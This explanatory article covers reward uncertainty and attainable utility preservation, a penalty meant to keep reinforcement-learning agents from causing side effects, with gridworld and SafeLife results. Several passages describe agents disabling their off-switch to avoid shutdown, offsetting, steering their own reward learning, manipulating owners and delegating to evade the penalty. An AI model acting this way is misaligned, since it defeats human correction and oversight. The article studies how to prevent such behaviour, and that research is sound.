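# Using sampled proxy objectives as stand-ins for unknown human preferences

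## Why an agent would be given many objectives instead of one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that stands in for what people want, and it comes from a formula that a designer writes or from a network trained on people's judgements. Nobody knows how to put everything people want into such a formula. One family of methods therefore gives the agent many candidate formulas and has it either do acceptably on all of them or avoid reducing its ability to do well on any of them. The candidates may range from careful guesses at what the designer meant to random numbers.

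Suppose a factory robot earns one point for every widget it finishes, and the shortest way from the parts bin to the workbench goes straight through a calibration machine. The reward formula has no term for the machine, so the robot loses no points for knocking it over, and a robot that has learned its job well will do so. The designer can add the missing term afterwards, but the machine stays broken. Researchers call a change like this a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require and that the stated reward ignores. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates side effects with a robotic factory assistant. It also notes, as motivation for its method, that such equipment can make various kinds of widget, so damaging it sets back many objectives at once, including the one the designer should have written.

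### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the robot, a state is the position and condition of everything in the factory. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

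The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy from state $s$ is the discounted total that it collects on average:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big],\qquad s_0=s.$$

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The attainable utility of a reward function $R$ at $s$, written $V^*_R(s)$, is the highest value that any policy can reach from $s$ under $R$.

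The true reward is the reward function that would fully express what people want. The agent has no access to it, so it works from a proxy reward that it receives or learns. A designer can try to close the gap by writing a better proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure, in bits, how much information a proxy carries about the true reward, and show that this quantity sets a minimum length for the message the designer has to supply. They argue that for a very capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes, the number of bits needed for safety is impractically large. Their theorem depends on disputable conditions about the environment, but the measure is useful regardless because it also applies to sets of rewards.

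For language models the proxy is usually a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score outputs by how much people would prefer them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how the general setting shrinks in this case. The state is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and there is normally no discounting. Developers start from a model that already writes competent text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train it to maximise

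$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is large when the trained model favours responses that the starting model would almost never have produced, and $\beta$ sets its strength. According to Lambert, most implementations still used it in 2026. It holds off overoptimisation, in which raising the proxy reward further lowers the true reward, as when a model learns to write long, confident answers that score well but are unhelpful. But the penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, so it restrains movement towards good responses as well as towards the reward model's mistakes. Disagreement among several reward models could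 provide some information about which scores are mistaken.

### Where the candidates come from

A sampled set is a collection of candidate objectives that stands in for the true reward. Its most important property is coverage, the degree to which doing well on the candidates, or protecting them, also means doing well on the true reward or protecting it. Coverage depends heavily on how the candidates were generated.

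The easiest way to produce the objectives is to generate them at random. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, a program creates each objective by giving every state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These objectives contain no information about people, and the method does not assume that the right one is among them.

A designer with evidence about people can do better than chance. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions, from which a program can sample. The result is a distribution because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A worker who always walks round the calibration machine may value it or may just dislike the noise. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) stresses that many pairings of a reward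 with a way of acting on it explain the same behaviour, so an inference from behaviour is only as good as its assumptions about how people act. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses evidence other than behaviour, treating the reward that the designer wrote down as a clue to what the designer meant.

Developers can also build a reward model ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined into one, by training several models on the same comparisons and varying only the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Each model is a repeated attempt at the same estimate, so the amount they disagree about a response roughly indicates how uncertain the estimate is, given the data. Their disagreement does not reveal mistakes that all the models share.

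Finally, the candidates can be the objectives of different people. More data need not remove disagreement among these objectives, because two people may want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses separate terms, each with its own weight, for disagreement within an ensemble of models and disagreement among human raters. The raters are simulated, so the paper shows how to account for the two kinds of disagreement more than it measures how real people differ.

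### What an agent can do with them

One option is to score each policy on every sampled objective and combine the scores cautiously. Under maximin, the agent takes the policy whose lowest score is highest. Under minimax regret, it compares each score with the best possible score on that objective and takes the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Softer versions start from the average score and subtract a penalty for disagreement among the objectives. Under all of these rules, the agent's behavior depends on which objectives were sampled, so they should be plausible accounts of what people want.

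Another option is to have the agent pursue an ordinary proxy reward and use the set of objectives only to calculate a penalty. At each step, for each objective in the set, the agent compares the attainable utility if it takes a possible action with the attainable utility if it takes the no-op, which means doing nothing. Any difference between the two adds to the penalty, as in the random-goal penalty of Turner and colleagues. Reward functions that the agent uses this way and never pursues are called auxiliary rewards.

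The remaining option is to prepare a policy for each objective in the family in advance, then choose between them once someone says which objective applies. A policy coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every preference in a given family. This approach takes more training but less guesswork, and it still needs someone to state a preference that the family contains.

### Why averaging is not enough

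A simpler approach would be to average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and maximise the result. But an agent that will learn nothing more about the true reward would then act as if it knew the average to be the true reward.

Fix a policy $\pi$ and let $R$ be a random reward function with mean $\bar R$. The policy and the environment together determine which states the agent passes through, and neither depends on which reward happens to be the true one. So the average over rewards can move inside the sum:

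$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^\pi(s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[R(s_t,a_t)\big]\right]=V_{\bar R}^\pi(s).$$

Schwarzer and colleagues prove this for bounded rewards when either $\gamma$ is below 1 or rewards stop after a fixed number of steps, extending an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir. Since the equality holds for every policy, the policy with the best average score is also the best policy under $\bar R$. An agent that maximizes the average score therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain the true reward is $\bar R$. Adding the KL penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward and so stays the same when averaged over rewards.

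Suppose a robot can make 10 widgets by taking the short path through a machine, which breaks it, or 8 by going the long way round. There is a 90 per cent chance that the machine is worthless and a 10 per cent chance that losing it is as bad as losing 15 widgets. The short path then scores 10 under the first candidate objective and −5 under the second, for a weighted average of 8.5, so a robot that maximises the average breaks the machine. It would do the same if it had been told that the machine was worth 1.5 widgets. A robot using maximin goes round, because its worst possible score is 8 that way and −5 on the short path. A robot using minimax regret also goes round, because the most it can fall short of the best available score is 2 that way and 13 on the short path.

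Averaging can still be rational. If the probabilities are right and people care about average reward, the robot chose correctly, because 8.5 is more than 8. Schwarzer and colleagues rely on the equivalence because it lets a program learn one mean reward and still act optimally given what it knows. An averaging agent would also avoid the machine in this example if the penalty were above 20 widgets. But its choice depends on the probabilities. If the designer's 10 per cent should have been 20, the short path averages 7 and the robot has made a permanent mistake. The mean reward would not have shown that the case was close or that the candidates disagreed sharply.

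Several authors want an agent's decisions to depend directly on how much its candidate objectives disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising an expected learned reward is not enough when the reward's variance is large, and recommends acting cautiously or asking a human. In its example, a model that proposes a new route for network traffic without knowing whether the operator would approve should explain the trade-off and ask. For language models, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of caution with the mean at one end, where uncertainty has no effect, and the lowest score in the ensemble at the other. In its example, eight of ten reward models give a suspect response a high score and two flag it. Taking the mean largely hides the two warnings, while taking the minimum ignores the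 eight high scores.

The equivalence fails if the agent will find out more. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that learns the true reward at some later time and switches to the best policy for it. Before the switch, only the mean reward matters. Afterwards, the agent collects the attainable utility of whichever reward turned out to be true, and the average of those is at least as large as the best value under the mean:

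$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max_\pi V_R^\pi(s)\big]\;\ge\;\max_\pi V_{\bar R}^\pi(s).$$

The difference between the two sides is the value of keeping one's options open until the answer arrives. This value shrinks to zero as the expected wait for the answer grows without limit. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that when the agent's own actions affect what it learns, the average reward depends on the agent's history. The agent can then gain by steering the learning process, in some cases even when doing so is certain to make it do worse on every candidate reward.

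### What random candidates can and cannot do

If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, averaging many such rewards brings every state's mean close to one half. The mean is typically off by about 0.05 with 30 draws and about 0.003 with 10,000. If it were exactly one half everywhere, every policy would have the same value, $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, and the agent would have no reason to prefer making widgets to doing nothing. A language model trained with a KL penalty would stay where it started, because a constant reward leaves only the penalty to optimise.

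With a finite number of draws, the mean is only nearly constant, which is much worse than exactly constant for an agent without such a penalty. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policy is best. An agent that maximises the mean of 10,000 random rewards will therefore pursue the leftover differences of 0.003 as hard as it would pursue the full-sized differences in a single random reward. Marklund and colleagues illustrate where this could lead by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot running an untrained policy falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, which is likely to be a catastrophe. Adding more draws does not help, because rewards that are independent of what people want contain no information about it,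 however many there are.

Random rewards still reflect the loss of the calibration machine, as long as the agent computes the attainable utility for each reward before averaging. Suppose the agent can reach any of nine states and stay there, and ignore the travel time. If each random reward assigns every state an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent would settle in the best state for each reward and receive 0.9 per step on average. If an accident leaves only four of those states within reach, the average drops to 0.8, and if it leaves one, to 0.5. The average falls even though none of the rewards refers to calibration machines, because a world with fewer reachable states serves most goals less well. Turner and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that when the mean reward is the same everywhere, the agent can only optimise this average ability until it learns the true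 reward.

Random rewards don't distinguish useful states from useless ones, so losing five states that nobody would ever want counts against the robot as much as losing five that the factory cannot run without. They also give the robot no reason to make widgets, so someone has to choose a reward for that.

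## Penalising changes in the ability to pursue random goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues tested in 2019, penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue random goals. The designer still writes the task reward, and AUP uses the auxiliary rewards, which represent the random goals, only to calculate the penalty.

A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler than a penalty but too strict. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that has to cross a room with one that has to make an omelette. The first can go round the vase in its path and lose only a little time, but the second has to break eggs. A penalty can deter the first robot from breaking the vase and still let the second make the omelette if it is larger than the gain from the shortcut and smaller than the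 reward for the omelette.

### Calculating the penalty

For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, the agent learns to estimate the Q-value of every action, assuming that it pursues only $R_i$ afterwards. It can learn all of these from the same experience, because one move from state $s$ to state $s'$ is informative about every reward at once. After each move it adjusts every estimate a little towards what it has just found:

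$$Q_{R_i}(s,a)\leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a)+\alpha\Big(R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a')-Q_{R_i}(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which these values differ from their values under the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

$$P(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The agent divides this by a scale term $Z(s)$, multiplies by a strength $\lambda$ that the designer chooses, and subtracts the result from the task reward $R$:

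$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\,P(s,a),\qquad Z(s)=\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary rewards, with Q-values of 8, 5 and 7 if it does nothing, so the scale term is 20. It can go straight ahead and break a vase, or start to walk round it.

| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Total change | Divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
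| Do nothing | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Walk round | 7.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the setting in most of the 2019 experiments, the robot's penalty is about 0.17 for breaking the vase and about 0.01 for each step of the detour. Nobody designed the three rewards with vases in mind. Breaking the vase increases the robot's ability to earn the second reward, because that reward's random values happen to be higher in a few states where the vase is broken. This increase adds to the penalty just as a decrease would.

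Whether the robot takes the detour also depends on how much reward it loses by arriving later. If arriving is worth one point and the discount factor is 0.9, the robot loses at most 0.1 points by arriving one step later. The detour reduces the penalty by about 0.15, so the robot walks round the vase. At a $\lambda$ of 0.3, the detour would reduce the penalty by only 0.07, and the robot might well go through the vase.

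The penalty is small for ordinary movement because most steps are easy to retrace. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state, and nothing changes while the agent waits, a step that the agent can undo with its next one changes each auxiliary value by at most 1, the maximum reward for a single time step. With the same rewards, an irreversible step can reduce an auxiliary value by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. With a discount factor of 0.9 this maximum is only 10, so ordinary steps look much more drastic relative to irreversible ones. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors did make their agents less likely to move.

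The scale term is there because the size of a reward function is arbitrary. If the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by 100, the penalty and the scale both grow a hundredfold, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward, however, weakens the penalty because it raises the scale without changing the differences. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this problem by using the penalty of some mild action as the scale.

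### Choosing how strong to make it

In these experiments, a $\lambda$ above 1 stops the agent from ever finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, meaning one run of the task, and after that the agent can collect nothing under any reward. In the vase example the auxiliary values would drop from 8, 5 and 7 to zero. The total change is then 20, which is exactly the scale term, so the ratio is 1 and the agent's reward for reaching the goal is

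$$R_{\text{AUP}}=1-\lambda.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by reaching the goal. When $\lambda$ is above 1, it would lose reward by reaching the goal and none by doing nothing, so it stays away. This limit doesn't depend on which auxiliary rewards the program drew, but it does depend on the goal being worth one point. If the designer multiplied the task reward by ten, the limit would be ten as well. The result is also partly an artefact of the set-up, because completing the task counts as the most drastic thing an agent can do only if the episode ends when the task is done.

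Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works well when the first useful behaviour is also safe, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and in one of their test levels the side effects returned at low values of $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says the original method's main limits include having no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often violations occur. The paper replaces the Q-values with other scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ during use, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

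Turner later raised a different worry about $\lambda$. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he described it as a knob for how much impact an AI system may have, and said he expected competing firms to keep turning it a little further until one went too far.

### What to compare an action with

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues treat this choice of baseline, the situation used for comparison, as separate from the choice of how to measure how far the actual situation departs from it. Any penalty for side effects requires both choices.

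The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. An agent penalised for every departure from this state has a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause, such as the hands of a clock moving or people eating their lunch.

An inaction baseline avoids this by using the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. It can fail when the agent's task is to prevent something. Krakovna and colleagues built a level in which a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Had the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase differs from the baseline and the agent is penalised for it at every step. With most of the penalties they tried, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour they call offsetting.

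Turner and colleagues use a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with not acting now, starting from the agent's current state. The agent receives a penalty for moving the vase only once, when it also receives the reward. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone.

The stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from preventing harm it has already set in motion. Filan raised an example with Turner from later work by Krakovna. A robot opens the front door on its way to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the penalty discourages the robot from closing the door, even though offsetting is desirable here. Turner agreed that the baseline doesn't distinguish between wind blowing through a door and people reacting to what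 the robot did, and said he didn't know a clean way to separate the two. Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest in *Low-impact agency* that some offsetting over a short period is desirable, and that the serious danger is undoing old changes that other people have since come to rely on.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous, which makes it a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving along a winding road, the no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash. The agent then isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to know about roads to specify it. Turner said in the interview that a good no-op leaves the agent able to do the right thing later, once somebody has told it what that is. He expected the whole approach to struggle where an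 agent has to make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on what people want.

### Why gains count as well as losses

The penalty uses the absolute change, which counts gains in ability as well as losses, because people need to be able to switch the agent off. Penalising gains would otherwise seem odd, since an agent that gets better at pursuing a random goal has probably not damaged anything.

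Suppose the designers are about to shut a robot down because it is doing the wrong thing. If it does nothing, it will soon be off and unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the off switch is a large gain by comparison under almost every auxiliary reward. A penalty that counts only losses would not penalise that gain, and the robot would also get to finish its task. A penalty on the absolute change would make disabling the switch one of the most heavily penalised actions available. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. They also warn that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

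Absolute values aren't enough, because the formula looks only one step ahead. In the test level for this problem, shutdown comes after two time steps unless the agent disables the switch first, so the agent can wait one step without being switched off. The Q-value of the no-op is what the agent would get by waiting once and then pursuing the auxiliary reward as well as it can, which usually means disabling the switch on the next step. The formula therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later. For an auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250.

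Their solution is a rollout, which uses a model of the environment to predict further ahead. The agent compares the auxiliary values it would have if it disabled the switch and then waited several steps with those it would have if it waited the whole time. It would still be running after the first sequence but off after the second, so the difference is close to the full value of every auxiliary reward. The same method detects other delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on a belt that will later carry it to the edge.

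Rollouts don't solve the problem for the robot at the front door, though. A rollout from opening the door includes a broken vase, so the robot is penalised for the breakage when it opens the door, even if it plans to close the door behind it. It is then penalised again for closing the door, because that changes the default outcome a second time.

### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues had measured side effects by which states of the world an agent could still reach. An earlier, simpler measure was how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act makes that return impossible and incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

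Relative reachability looks at every state instead. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a factor of $\gamma_r$ for each step the journey takes, and is 0 if the agent can never arrive:

$$\rho(x,y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x,y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73. If the agent is in state $s_t$ and the baseline is $s'_t$, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

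$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(\rho(s'_t,s)-\rho(s_t,s),\,0\big).$$

Each term in relative reachability is a loss of attainable utility. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 when the agent arrives at a particular state and 0 otherwise. With the same discounting, the most an agent can get from this reward equals that state's reachability. Relative reachability is therefore attainable utility preservation with one such reward for every state, counting only the losses.

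Krakovna and colleagues were led to this measure by a test level in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact original arrangement after either push, so the simpler measure gives both the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter path. Pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable, including all those in which the box is anywhere else. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility pushed the box to the right under all three baselines.

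Relative reachability needs no random draws, but it requires a reachability value for every pair of states, which means a million values in a world of 1,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact version is impractical beyond small grids. Sampled auxiliary rewards require one Q-function each, so the amount of computation depends on how many rewards the agent needs.

### Results in five small worlds

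Turner and colleagues tested their method in gridworlds, which are simple simulated levels made of squares. In each one, an agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps.

- In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- In Damage, the shortest path runs into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch.
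- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back.
- In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the side effect is stopping it.

The agent receives one point for completing its task. When scoring the agent, the experimenters also subtract two points for the side effect, but the agent never sees this penalty. Completing the task without the side effect scores 1, completing it with the side effect scores −1, and doing neither scores 0. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score is 0.

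A program drew 30 new auxiliary rewards for each trial, and the learning curves are averages over 50 trials. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000 to learn the auxiliary Q-functions. The model-free version used only what it had learned and the one-step comparison. The full version also had a perfect model of the level, which it used to plan nine steps ahead and calculate rollouts. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. In this table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

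| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model-free AUP | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

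Most of the failures can be predicted from the arguments above. The starting-state agent stopped the pallet, the inaction agent put the vase back, and the agent penalised only for losses in ability disabled the off-switch. The model-free agent also disabled the switch, because it had no rollouts. It left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those values it would not finish any task that ends at a goal.

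The last row doesn't show that random rewards are better than one reward per state. Relative reachability was run with the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five levels with their baseline and absolute values. In separate experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the two measures did equally well with the stepwise baseline. Random rewards are attractive because far fewer of them did as well as one reward per state.

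When Turner and colleagues tried fewer than 30 auxiliary rewards, five were enough. But the levels are tiny. In a later essay, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner notes that Correction has only about 19 states, and that small samples hurt performance most in Options, which has significantly more. A realistic world could therefore have needed an enormous number of random rewards, but later experiments needed only one in worlds based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules.

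Both teams also had help that a designer outside the laboratory would lack. Turner and colleagues gave their best agent a perfect model of its world. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best score on a measure that included the hidden side effect. These experiments show that the agent behaves well at some penalty strength, but finding that strength is harder when nobody knows what the side effects will be.

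### Why random goals might protect the right one

Turner and colleagues propose that this works because attainable utilities are correlated across reward functions. An action that makes one goal much harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too, including goals that seem unrelated. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. If attainable utilities are correlated in this way, an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the true reward as well.

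Their evidence that attainable utilities are related is that five random rewards were enough. If the utilities were unrelated, they argue, a program would have to generate a huge number of random rewards before it hit on one that resembled an instruction to avoid side effects. This is reasonable, but the side effects in these levels are large compared with the levels themselves. In Options, a crate stuck in a corner makes a substantial share of the possible states unreachable. A small random sample of rewards could miss damage that closes off only a tiny fraction of the possible states.

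Turner told Filan that in 2019 he had no formal account of why the method worked. He had only intuitions, such as that an agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. He went on to study what he calls power, the average attainable utility over a whole range of goals, partly in order to find out. Part of the connection is simple. Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in the $i$-th of $n$ auxiliary values. Then

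$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta_i|\;\ge\;\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\right|,$$

because gains and losses can cancel on the right but not on the left. The right-hand side is the change in average ability, so an agent can't gain or lose much power in this sense without paying at least that much in penalty. In the earlier example of nine reachable states, an accident that leaves four of them lowers the average reward per step from 0.9 to 0.8. With many random rewards, the penalty for it would be about a ninth of the scale term. An action that helped half of the goals and hurt the other half equally would leave average power unchanged, and the agent would still pay for it.

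The kind of description that random goals are defined over also matters. Filan gave the example of a gas, which one can describe by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule. People care about temperature and pressure, and random goals about molecules would be a poor guide to side effects that anyone would recognise. Turner answered that the auxiliary rewards should use the same sort of description as the task reward, with the world already divided into meaningful objects. Someone had already made this division in the gridworlds, where the state consists of an agent and a few objects such as a crate, a person or a vase, so even a random function of the state depends on things that matter to the test.

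### Whether the agent's abilities are the right ones to measure

Filan's main objection was that the penalty measures the robot's losses instead of the human's. When a robot breaks my vase, the problem is that I no longer have a vase, and the robot's reduced ability to do things with vases seems irrelevant.

Turner's practical reason was that a designer knows what actions a robot can take and can calculate what it could achieve with them, whereas nobody knows how to write down everything a person could do. The more principled reason was that a person who can still correct the robot can use its abilities. If the robot can still do what the person really wants, and the person can still make it do so, the person's loss is limited. Turner admitted that this assumes the robot's success is a fair measure of the person's, which isn't always true. For example, a robot might be able to drink more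 coffee per minute than its owner.

The second reply makes the method depend on people keeping control of the agent. Filan suggested that the penalty is more useful the more correctable the agent already is, and Turner agreed. Penalising gains in ability discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch, but does much less to prevent manipulation. An agent that persuades its owner not to use the switch has not necessarily become any better at pursuing random goals. Turner said the penalty alone wouldn't lead him to call a sufficiently capable AUP agent correctable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a penalty of this type as one of several objectives in strict order of priority, with a separate objective for keeping the shutdown switch accessible and the task itself last.

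Measuring only the agent's own abilities also leaves room for delegation. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent to gain the abilities instead.

The penalty can also miss harm that happens far away. It can detect that a robot has knocked over a machine on its way across the factory, because that changes what the robot can do next. But in a note added to his essay in 2021, Turner wrote that effects on the other side of the world may not show up in the agent's auxiliary values at all, and that he expected trouble where an agent has no body and doesn't physically handle the things it affects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) responds to the same limitation by first ruling out actions that would be unacceptable for the recipient of the agent's care. The agent can then pursue its own objective only among the actions that remain.

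## The random-goal penalty in larger environments and language-model agents

The random-goal penalty had worked in levels so small that an agent could visit every state many times. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried it in worlds with billions of states, which required another way of generating random goals.

### Goals that an agent can learn

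In the 2019 gridworlds, each state had its own randomly drawn reward. The agent therefore couldn't infer one state's reward from another's, however similar the states were, and had to visit each state to learn its reward. Training in the larger worlds usually lasted five million steps. Even if every step had reached a new state, the agent would have seen only 0.5 per cent of a billion states.

A neural network usually makes predictions about an unfamiliar state from similar states in its training data. When each state's reward is random and independent, similar states give no information about a new one, so the best guess is the average reward, one half. A network that had learned as well as possible would therefore predict nearly the same value for every action, and the penalty, which is the difference between two such values, would almost disappear.

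Turner and colleagues needed a reward that would be similar for similar states, and they got one from an autoencoder. In this type of neural network, an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. They trained one on screens from random play, limited the encoder's output to a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Similar screens tend to get similar numbers, so another network can learn to predict how much of this reward the agent could collect.

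Nobody chose what the encoder's one number would track, but it is less arbitrary than the 2019 rewards because training pushes the encoder to use it for whatever helps most in rebuilding the screen. The number probably reflects large patterns better than single cells, and the agent receives no penalty for changes that never affect the number.

### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds these worlds on the rules of the Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around the grid adding and removing cells. It earns reward for filling marked squares with living cells or for clearing red ones. Green patterns among the targets do not affect the reward, and a careless agent can easily set off a chain of changes that destroys them.

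The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. It measures how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4. The agent never receives this score. Wainwright and Eckersley regard training on it as cheating, because anyone who knows that green cells matter can train an agent to avoid them, whereas real side effects are too numerous to list.

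Training had three phases:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent acts at random, and the autoencoder trains on the screens it sees.
2. For the next million steps, a network learns Q-values for the encoder's number.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent learns the task with the penalty in place, while $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. If $\lambda$ became too large too soon, the agent would settle for doing nothing.

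The penalty is the same as in the gridworlds, except that it uses a single auxiliary reward and no scale term, so these values of $\lambda$ are not comparable with the earlier 0.67.

The main comparison, shown in the two middle columns, is between the random-goal agent and plain PPO, an agent trained with the same standard algorithm (proximal policy optimisation) but on the task reward alone. Turner and colleagues also tried a simple state-change penalty, which lowers the agent's reward for every cell that differs from its starting value.

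| Task | Reward | Side effects | State-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill squares, static world | higher | 27.8% | also few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Fill squares, static world with more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Clear red cells, static world | about equal | about 75% | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Fill squares while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

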